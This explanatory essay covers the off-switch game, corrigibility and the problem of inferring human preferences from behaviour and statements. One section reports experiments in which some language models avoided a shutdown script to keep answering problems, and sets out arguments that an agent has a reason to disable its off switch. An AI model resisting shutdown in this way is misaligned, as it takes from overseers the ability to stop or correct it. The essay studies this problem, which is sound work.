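# Imperfect knowledge of human preferences and whether an AI agent will defer

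## Why uncertainty about a person's preferences is supposed to make an AI defer

An AI agent is a computer system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. Examples include a program that plans a route and one that books travel, answers mail and spends money on someone's behalf. The people who run an agent usually want to keep the power to stop it. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against either. In much of their work on the subject, they ask what could give a capable agent a reason to behave this way.

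One proposal, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, is to build an agent that pursues what people want but is unsure what that is. Such an agent has a reason to heed human objections, since an objection is evidence that it was about to do the wrong thing. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model, makes this argument precise enough to prove as a theorem. The theorem is correct, but how far it applies to real people and machines depends on how well a person's decision reveals what the person wants, and most of the dispute over the proposal is about that.

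### The trouble with a fixed goal

In the standard model of AI, as Russell (2022) calls it in *If We Succeed*, the designer fixes an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route-finder minimises a quantity such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and learns the behaviour that collects the highest total. Things go wrong when the reward doesn't match what the designer wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

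A robot can have a reason to resist the obvious remedy of being switched off. Suppose that its goal is worth V by its own measure if it keeps running and nothing if it stops, and that someone will press the off switch with probability q. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 − q)V, while disabling it is worth V, which is more whenever V and q are both above zero. Steve Omohundro made the general point in 2008 that staying on is a means to nearly any end, so a machine can have a reason to stay on without caring about its own existence.

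The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more careful version in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. It concerns an agent that can raise or lower the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Under six conditions, most of them familiar requirements of rational choice, the agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it presses the button itself. The least familiar condition is that the agent ranks only the results and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

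It is less clear how far this applies to machines that people might actually build. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying on can serve one of those goals but damage the set as a whole, so the argument needs a premise about what else the agent cares about and how much. Tests on existing systems do not settle the matter either. In a 2026 study that Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) managed to keep answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. A request to comply with shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but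 only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the experimenters told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance vanished in three leading models once the prompt explained that the way to shut down was to request the next problem.

The experimenters had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think shutdown was more than an interruption. One could conclude from Thorstad's discussion that it would be wrong to read a drive for survival into the result. That seems fair, because unclear instructions explain a good deal of it.

 

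The tests do show that a competent system sometimes treats a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. If a machine is sure of its goal, the goal itself gives it little reason to leave the off switch alone, and the Berkeley proposal is an attempt to provide one.

### Preferences and the assistance game

In this literature, a preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, regardless of what the person says or does. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that ranking. A ranking of outcomes alone does not settle whether a 60 per cent chance of a good hotel stay outweighs a 40 per cent chance of a bad one, so Russell takes preferences to cover gambles as well as sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible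 utilities weighted by their probabilities.

These preferences are in people, and a machine has to find out about them. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the things a person might want before it has any evidence. Its posterior is the probabilities it gives them after taking the evidence into account. Russell counts choices and commands as evidence, but also inaction, permissions, artifacts and social structures.

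The assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, formalizes this problem. A person and an agent act in a shared world. A parameter, θ, fixes the person's reward function. The person observes θ at the start and the agent does not, though both know the prior over it. At each step, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The agent's task is to satisfy the person's preferences without adopting them as its own tastes. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should get coffee for the person, not for itself.

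Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose the agent initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acted as though alone, she would make two staples. The agent, expecting her to act that way, would conclude that θ is below one half, take its average as 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. Making one of each instead is worth 0.02 less to her at first, but if the agent understands it as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share a payoff, she has a reason to teach the agent and it has a reason to learn from her, even though the game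 specifies neither aim.

Such games become hard to solve as the number of possible goals grows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero gave effective help in the video game Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This result answers some of the doubt about whether the computation is feasible, but it does not show whether people outside a video game have goals that their behaviour reveals so clearly.

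### Three moves and their payoffs

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to an agent's decision about a single action. U is the action's utility to the person, and switching the agent off has utility 0, so a positive U means the person is better off if the action goes ahead. The person knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action, waiting, and doing what the person decides.

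| Agent's move | Payoff if the person would approve | Payoff if the person would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Every payoff in the table is the person's utility, which the agent is also trying to maximise. Her answer affects the result only if the agent defers. In this model, a rational person approves exactly when U is at least 0.

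To simplify the comparison, let G be the expected value of max(U, 0) and L the expected value of max(−U, 0), both calculated with the agent's own probabilities. G is the average good the action would do, counting harmful cases as zero. L is the average harm, counting good cases as zero.

Since U always equals max(U, 0) − max(−U, 0), acting at once is worth G − L. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers, the action goes ahead when U is at least 0 and otherwise nothing happens, so the payoff is max(U, 0) and its expected value is G. Deferring therefore beats acting by L, the harm that the person's veto prevents, and beats switching off by G, the good that would otherwise go undone. What counts is the margin over the better of these two alternatives:

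Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(L, G).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. It is strictly positive whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good for the person and some to it being bad. This is Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write G as E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), which is the probability of a benefit times its average size, and L as E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0), which is the same product for harm. The reasoning closely resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

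Even if the agent is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, L is above zero and deferring is still better, though by a smaller margin. When the agent's beliefs about U form a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ, deferring gains about 0.40σ. The gain drops to about 0.08σ if the curve is centred one standard deviation above 0, and to under 0.01σ if it is centred two standard deviations above.

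When the agent is fully certain, either G or L is zero, and it gains nothing by asking. If it is sure the action is good and expects the person to answer correctly, it is indifferent between asking and acting. But if it thinks she might say no by mistake, even rarely, it does better to act without asking. It then behaves like the machine in the standard model, which is why the proposal needs the agent to be uncertain.

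### A hotel booking

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Robbie, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie believes that every value of U from −40 to 60 is equally likely.

The average of the range is 10, so booking at once is worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet likes the idea, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so G = 0.6 × 30 = 18. There is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes it, with an average harm of 20, so L = 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking at once is therefore worth 18 − 8 = 10, as before, while deferring is worth 18, so Robbie gains 8, which equals L, by asking first.

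The model assumes that asking Harriet a question doesn't reduce her utility. If it did, for example because she was in a meeting, Robbie would still ask as long as the reduction was less than 8.

If Robbie could only book or do nothing, its uncertainty would not affect its choice. It would book, just as it would if it were certain that U was 10. In general, an agent that cannot learn more about a reward function will behave the same way if its range of beliefs is replaced with their average. This is no longer true once Robbie can ask, because a Robbie certain that U is 10 values asking at 10, the same as booking, while the uncertain Robbie values asking at 18.

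### A person who answers at random

Suppose that Harriet still says yes 60 per cent of the time, but her answers have nothing to do with the hotel. If Robbie defers, there is a 60 per cent chance of a booking worth 10 on average and a 40 per cent chance of nothing, which gives an expected value of 6. Robbie should book without asking, because that is worth 10 on average.

If a person approves with a fixed probability p whatever the value of U, deferring is worth p(G − L). This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and G − L, the value of acting, so deferring can never be worth more than the better of the two. At most it ties, as when the person is certain to approve an action that the agent would have taken anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with an earlier result by Nate Soares and colleagues, who could at best make an agent indifferent about its off switch.

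Harriet says yes equally often in both versions of the story, but deferring is worth 18 in one and 6 in the other. The difference of 12 is the covariance between her approval and U, which measures how strongly her approval is tied to how good a booking is for her. An agent has no reason to preserve an off switch because lightning might trip it. It has a reason when a person controls the switch, but only to the extent that the person's use of it reflects what they want.

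### Where the proof needs perfect access

The argument depends on the person through π(U), the probability that she approves an action whose utility is U. Deferring is worth the expected value of π(U) × U, which equals G if she always approves when U is positive and always rejects when it is negative. If she sometimes errs over any range of utilities that the agent thinks possible, deferring is worth less than G. The values of acting and of switching off don't change, so deferring is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as they are. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even people who usually choose well and err mostly when little is at stake.

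The proof requires what Neth calls perfect access, meaning the agent is certain to learn the person's actual preference from the person's response. Harriet's answer has to reveal only whether U is above or below zero, so she need not know, or tell Robbie, whether the hotel is worth 5 to her or 50. Requiring certainty is much more demanding. The expected values are calculated from the agent's own beliefs about the person, so Robbie may not defer to a perfectly reliable Harriet if it doubts her, but will defer to a careless one if it is certain her answer is right.

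The theorem also assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise the person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting a machine to do so is a difficult open problem. Another premise is that the person's response is the agent's only source of further information about U, a condition that *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. Even if both premises are true, the proof fails without perfect access.

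Perfect access can fail in different ways, one of which is that the preference may not exist. Harriet may have no view on whether a room over the harbour is worth the price until Robbie asks, and the view she then forms may depend on how Robbie words the question. In that case, there was no fact about U for her to report.

Even if she does have a settled preference, the evidence may not reveal it. She might have refused because she dislikes the hotel or because she wants to seem frugal. If both explanations predict the same answers on every occasion Robbie can observe, more answers won't help Robbie tell them apart.

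Robbie may also misread evidence that would settle the matter for an ideal observer. It might mishear a yes as a no, or have a wrong model of how Harriet makes decisions. A better microphone or a better model of Harriet would help with these errors. Neither would help if the evidence fits two explanations equally well, or if Harriet has no preference for the evidence to reveal.

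## What a person's behaviour reveals about their preferences

Suppose Robbie has watched Harriet book hotels for years before it proposes one itself. Her bookings are evidence about U only if Robbie assumes something about how her preferences lead to her choices. Robbie first records what she chose and what else she could have chosen. It then adopts a rule linking preferences to choices, for instance that she always books the hotel she likes best. Finally, it discards any preferences that would have led her, under that rule, to choose something else. If the rule allows for mistakes, Robbie lowers the probability of those preferences instead of discarding them.

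Several quite different sets of preferences usually fit the bookings, even when the rule is right. The bookings alone also cannot show whether the rule is right, and this is the harder problem.

### Revealed preference

Since Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper on consumer behaviour, economists have worked with a simple rule of this kind, that people choose what they prefer. If Harriet books the harbour hotel when she could have afforded the station hotel, she has revealed a preference for the harbour. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, she can't reveal the opposite on another occasion. The strong axiom also rules out longer cycles, so if she chooses the harbour over the park and the park over the station, she can't choose the station over the harbour. As the reference article *Revealed Preference* explains, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a consumer's demand satisfies the strong axiom exactly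 when some ranking of goods could account for it.

The axioms test whether a person's choices are consistent, but people can make the same mistake consistently. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. This person's purchases may satisfy every axiom, but the ranking that fits them puts smoking above not smoking. Choices also depend on beliefs. Harriet might book a room next to a nightclub because she thinks the club has closed down.

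An economist who infers a preference from a choice has to assume that the person knows the options, picks the one she prefers, and wants the same things from one purchase to the next. Online services often make these assumptions for practical reasons. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, recount that Netflix first used customers' film ratings but came to rely on what they watched. They also cite an experiment on "negative engagement", in which people clicked on more links because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that counted those clicks as preferences would have kept making it hard for them to find it.

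### One rational person, many reward functions

Suppose for now that Harriet knows her options and never makes a mistake. In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The behaviour takes the form of a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is best. The set is large, and they treated its size as a central difficulty.

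The set of reward functions consistent with Harriet's behaviour always includes one that gives zero reward for everything. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal under that reward, because if nothing matters to Harriet, she can't make a mistake. The set also includes rescaled versions of every reward function in it, since doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. Adding 5 to the reward at every step doesn't change it either, provided she can't change the number of steps.

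Reward shaping gives a less obvious family of alternatives. Engineers sometimes add bonus rewards to help a system learn faster, and a careless bonus can have the same effect as the reward that led the vacuum robot to dump its dirt. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that never changes the best policy. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. When the person moves from s to s′ by action a, replace the reward R with

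R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward one step later carries compared with a reward now. Over a whole sequence of steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except −Φ at the starting state. Harriet can't change where she starts, so the bonus adds the same amount to everything she might do.

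Suppose Harriet always walks to work through the park and never along the high street. One explanation is that arriving by the park is worth 10 to her, arriving by the high street is worth 8, and the walk itself is worth nothing. Shaping changes these rewards by giving each place a potential. With the discount factor γ taken as 1 because the walk is short, each step gains the potential of the place she enters and loses that of the place she leaves. If the park has a potential of 6 and everywhere else has 0, entering the park becomes worth 6 and arriving from it 4. The park route still adds up to 10 and the high street to 8, so an observer can't tell from her choice of route whether she enjoys the park or just likes where it leads. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to keep the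 best policy the same.

A person's mistakes can help an observer learn her preferences. A person is noisily rational if she usually picks the better option and errs less often when more is at stake. In the standard formula, she picks an option that is better by d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a higher β means fewer errors. With β = 1, she picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when d = 1 and 98 per cent of the time when d = 4, so the frequency of her errors reveals how strongly she prefers it, whereas error-free choices would reveal only how she ranks the options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, although the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

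Noise in Harriet's choices doesn't help an observer tell the two explanations of the park route apart. Both give the route an advantage of 2, so both predict that a noisily rational Harriet takes it 88 per cent of the time. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much an observer still can't determine about a closely related kind of noisy chooser. With 10 places and 4 possible actions in each, the observer has 40 rewards to find. The chances of the 4 actions in each place must add up to 1, so the chooser's behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers. The 10 missing numbers are the values of being in each place, and the observer can set them to anything and still find rewards that fit the behaviour.

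An observer could learn more by watching Harriet act on the same rewards under different conditions. Suppose she becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.5. If she enjoys the park, the park route is now worth 6 + 2 = 8 to her and the high street 4, so she takes the park 98 per cent of the time. If she only likes where it leads, the values are 5 and 4, and she takes it 73 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove in general that observing behaviour under two discount rates, or in two environments, identifies the rewards up to an added constant if the two differ in the right way. The observer has to know both discount rates and the amount of noise in advance. When the two settings are nearly alike, a small error in estimating behaviour can also produce a large error in the inferred rewards.

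### When the ambiguity is harmless

Robbie only needs to know Harriet's reward function well enough to help her. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result in that use. Doubling all of Harriet's rewards doesn't change which hotel Robbie should book, and shaping doesn't change the directions it should give her for walking to work. The all-zero reward isn't harmless, because it would make every booking equally good. If Robbie assumes that Harriet is noisily rational, it can rule this reward out, since someone who cared about nothing would choose at random and Harriet plainly doesn't.

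Knowing how a person ranks the outcomes is enough to choose for them only when the outcomes are certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any numbers in the right order represent a ranking equally well. If Harriet likes the harbour hotel best, then the park hotel, then staying at home, her ranking fits both 10, 9 and 0 and 10, 1 and 0. But suppose the harbour hotel is overbooked, and booking it leaves her with a 50 per cent chance of ending up at home. That gamble is worth 5 on either scale, so Robbie should book the park hotel if it is worth 9 and the harbour hotel if the park hotel is worth 1.

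The most serious problem arises when circumstances change. Suppose Harriet's usual hotel assigns rooms by lot, half with a sea view and half facing the street, and her bookings reveal that a stay is worth 10 to her on average. She might value a sea-view room at 30 and a street room at −10, or both at 10, or the sea view at −10 and the street at 30. If only street rooms are left, U is −10, 10 or 30, and her past bookings can't show which. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the chances of the outcomes have changed, some reward function fits all the old evidence perfectly and gives actions any chosen average value in the new setting. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, as they do in the hotel example.

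This kind of ignorance supports the argument for deference, because a correct answer from Harriet would give Robbie information that her past bookings could not. But saying yes or no is also behaviour, so Robbie needs a rule for interpreting it, and so far the rule has been that Harriet is rational or nearly so.

### When the observer doesn't know how the person errs

In the formula for noisy choice, Harriet's behaviour depends on β multiplied by d, so if she cared twice as much and were half as careful, she would behave in exactly the same way. An observer who doesn't know how error-prone she is can't work out from her behaviour how much she cares.

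In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and the planner p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all her biases and blind spots. A pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows all of π, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so it could learn nothing more by watching her.

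Even so, every possible reward function R is compatible with her behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π. Because the proof is only one line long, it is easy to dismiss as a trick, so Armstrong and Mindermann look closely at three of these degenerate planner-reward pairs.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
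| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always does the worst thing |

Any sensible account of Harriet also has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which all her preferences are reversed and she acts against them, so when she says no to the hotel, she wants it.

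The observer needs some reason to reject these stories, even though nobody believes them, because picking the wrong one can lead to very bad results. If every reward function is still possible, then whatever the agent does, its result under at least one of them falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Trying more environments doesn't help as it did for Cao and colleagues, since π already covers them all.

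### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists usually rule out absurd hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A short program can recover Harriet's policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The mirror image of a sensible account adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

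A sensible account, on the other hand, probably has to contain much more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to distinguish error from taste, and people disagree about how to do that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a puzzle about gambles in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

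Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that the mirror image is about as complex as the original, in both cases for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples like those above. Mirror images that are about equally complex can also differ in probability. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But which mirror image is favoured could depend on quirks of the programming language that have nothing to do with Harriet.

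The theorem also covers only outward behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, yet both explain the call. Someone who could inspect how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she had, but only if they knew which parts of the process represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. The theorem doesn't imply that Alice has no real goal, or that an observer with some extra assumptions couldn't find it.

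### Odds that never move

Suppose that Robbie, an agent that learns from evidence, has two explanations for why Harriet stays in modest hotels. The first, with a probability of 0.7, is that she prefers them and books what she prefers. The second, with a probability of 0.3, is that she would be happier in a grand hotel, even after paying for it, but an old habit of thrift usually keeps her from booking one. Under both explanations, she books a modest hotel nine times in ten.

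After n bookings, k of them modest, the odds in favour of the first account are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / (0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ) = 7/3.

The second fraction is always 1, so the odds stay at 7 to 3 however many bookings Harriet makes. The bookings are strong evidence that she isn't choosing by tossing a coin, since eighteen modest bookings out of twenty are nearly 1,600 times as likely under either account as they would be if she were. But they don't help us tell whether she likes modest hotels or is in the habit of booking them.

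Suppose Robbie is now considering a grand hotel, worth −10 to Harriet under the first account and 30 under the second. Robbie estimates that booking it at once is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 30 = 2. With perfect access, deferring would be worth 0.3 × 30 = 9. But if the same habit governs her answer, she will say no nine times in ten whichever account is true. Deferring is then worth only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, less than booking at once, as it was with the Harriet who answered at random. Her answer is as ambiguous as the rest of her behaviour, so Robbie has no reason to wait for it.

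### Assuming something about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out each other's preferences all the time and mostly agree. Since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them would let an agent infer the rest from data. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They doubt that anyone could write out the full list by hand.

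Even a modest assumption can make a lot of evidence useful. Suppose Robbie assumes that habits influence people less when they have had time to think. If Harriet's thrift is only a habit, she might book a grand hotel 60 per cent of the time when she is in no hurry. If she really prefers modest hotels, she would still book a grand one only 10 per cent of the time. A single unhurried booking of a grand hotel then shifts the odds from 7 to 3 in favour of a real preference to 18 to 7 in favour of a habit. The assumption lets Robbie use the bookings as evidence, although the bookings could never have justified the assumption itself.

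Evans and colleagues built assumptions of this sort into a working program. Their simulated person walks around a small grid of streets with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The person may have false beliefs, such as thinking the noodle shop is open when it has closed. They may also give in to temptation because of hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is valued at $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, valued at $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, valued at $3.23. Such a person makes plans and then abandons them. If they don't foresee this, they take the shortest route to the café, pass a doughnut shop and go in. A person who does foresee it takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

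The program takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how well each one explains the observed routes. In one test, the person ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and took the long way round to a café on a third. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, even though they had chosen doughnuts more often, because avoiding temptation explains the detour well. A version that did not allow for inconsistency over time inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as an error.

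Evans and colleagues also asked human judges about the same behaviour. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of a new trip. Another 71 people, who had not seen that evidence, wrote explanations in their own words, and they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's top three explanations were also false beliefs, simple preferences and temptation.

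The 54 per cent is too close to an even split to say that most people would side with the program. A more basic limitation is that the judges' opinions are the only standard of success, since a figure on a grid has no true preference to check against. The experiments therefore support only the claim that the program reasons about doughnuts roughly as people do. That is useful if an agent needs the assumptions that people share. Evans and colleagues list better standards and more realistic settings as priorities. The wider field had not got much further by 2023, when Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's survey, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found that methods for identifying irrational agents were still limited and often required prior knowledge of the agent.

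Learning people's biases at all also carries a risk, which Gorman and Armstrong illustrate with a simulated video service. Each simulated user has five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and both affect whether they watch a video to the end. When a system had information on all ten and tried to get videos watched, users finished about 77 per cent of them, but were left worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. When a system chose what users would prefer, they finished only 46 per cent, but their average score was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from them. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because the harm came from a system whose goal was to get videos watched. An agent whose goal was to satisfy Harriet's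 preferences could use the same information to keep cliffhangers away from her.

To infer Harriet's preferences from her bookings, Robbie would have to know which of her habits were weaknesses, and a program can only find the weaknesses that its designers thought to include. If Harriet errs in some other way, Robbie will explain her bookings by whichever preference or bias on its list fits them best. Its model of her is then misspecified, meaning that it excludes the true explanation, and further bookings may only make Robbie more confident in the wrong one.

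## What a person's statements and approvals reveal about their preferences

Robbie can't tell from Harriet's bookings whether she likes modest hotels or only books them out of habit, so the obvious step is to ask her. She knows things about herself that no record of bookings contains, and she can talk about situations she has never been in. If she says that thrift is a bad habit and that she would love a grand hotel, Robbie seems to learn quickly what even a long record of bookings could not show.

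Robbie can learn what she prefers from her answer, though, only if three steps go right. She has to have a true belief about her preference, she has to put that belief into words, and Robbie has to receive the words and understand them as she meant them. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and each step independently reverses it one time in twenty. Robbie then ends up with the right answer only 86 per cent of the time, including the rare cases in which two reversals cancel out.

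Neth lists four causes of misleading signals. A noisy channel garbles Harriet's words before they reach Robbie. Self-deception gives her a false belief about what she wants. In the other two cases, lying and answering strategically, she knows what she wants but says something else.

### What a better microphone can fix

Engineers can do a lot to reduce errors from a noisy channel. If Robbie mishears one answer in twenty and its errors are independent, it can ask three times and go with the majority, which cuts the error rate to about 0.7 per cent. A button on a screen might work even better. But asking again won't help if Harriet is lying, because she can repeat the lie.

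In the assistance game she has no reason to lie, since Robbie wants only what is good for her. Outside the game, she may have a reason if other people can see her answer. Her sister may have picked the hotel and be sitting next to her, or her employer may read the messages. Designers can remove some of these reasons by giving her a private way to answer, but they can't check that none is left.

Harriet may also mislead Robbie even when she wants it to succeed. Suppose the hotel is worth 20 to her, but she says no because she thinks Robbie will then find one worth 30. If Robbie infers from this sensible refusal that U is below zero, it is wrong. Similarly, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) note in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* that shoppers may answer strategically if they suspect their answers will influence future prices.

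Economists have designed ways of asking that remove this motive. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a person states the most she would pay for something, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she has to buy at that price. Otherwise she can't buy. Suppose a mug is worth $10 to Harriet. If she states $14 and the price is $12, she loses $2. If she states $6 and the price is $8, she misses a gain of $2. Stating $10 avoids both. A Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, works for the same reason. These methods need a finished product to sell and a real payment, so they offer little help to an agent deciding whether to stop what it is doing.

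Self-deception is the hardest of the four to deal with, because the person is sincere. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people endorse some of their preferences and disown others, and may want to be a certain kind of person even at a cost to themselves. If Harriet would like to be adventurous, she may sincerely say that she loves hostels when she doesn't, and even a perfect lie detector would not catch the error. Robbie might notice that she sleeps badly in hostels and leaves early, but would have to interpret that behaviour too.

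### Building an agent that believes everything

Designers might try to avoid these problems by making Robbie treat whatever people say about their preferences as true. Neth doubts that every training method would allow this, but his main objection is that such an agent would misunderstand people. His example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. An agent that ruled out misleading statements would play it badly. It would also do badly at many real tasks, so Neth thinks people are unlikely to use it for anything critical.

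Even ordinary politeness would cause problems. Suppose Harriet tells her sister that the hotel was lovely and then tells Robbie never to book it again. If Robbie can't consider the possibility that she was being polite, it has to conclude that she changed her mind between the two conversations. More evidence won't correct this mistake, because evidence can't raise the probability of an explanation that starts at zero.

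A narrower rule would let Robbie expect lies from anyone except Harriet when she answers its proposals. Such an agent could still play Diplomacy, so Neth's example doesn't rule it out. But it would misunderstand Harriet, the person it most needs to understand. If she agreed to a hotel because she was tired of being asked, Robbie would be certain that she liked it and would plan her next five trips accordingly.

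### Saying and paying

Researchers can measure how far people's words depart from their actions by comparing what they say they would pay with what they do pay. Typically, some people state a figure with nothing at stake, while others take part in an auction or lottery and may have to pay. Sometimes the same people do both. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies of consumer products, with about 24,000 hypothetical answers and 21,000 real ones. On average, the hypothetical figures were 21 per cent higher than the real ones.

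The gap was wider for more valuable products, perhaps because people can forget their budgets when they aren't really paying. It was also about 10 percentage points wider when researchers inferred what people would pay from their choices among several products than when they asked directly. Many marketing researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that choosing among products is more like shopping.

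Other reviews have found larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. The pooled estimate in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* is a factor of 1.79, with an interval from 1.56 to 2.04. Individual results in that review ranged from 0.7, an understatement, to 11.8. The hypothetical and real surveys often used different methods, which may explain part of the gap.

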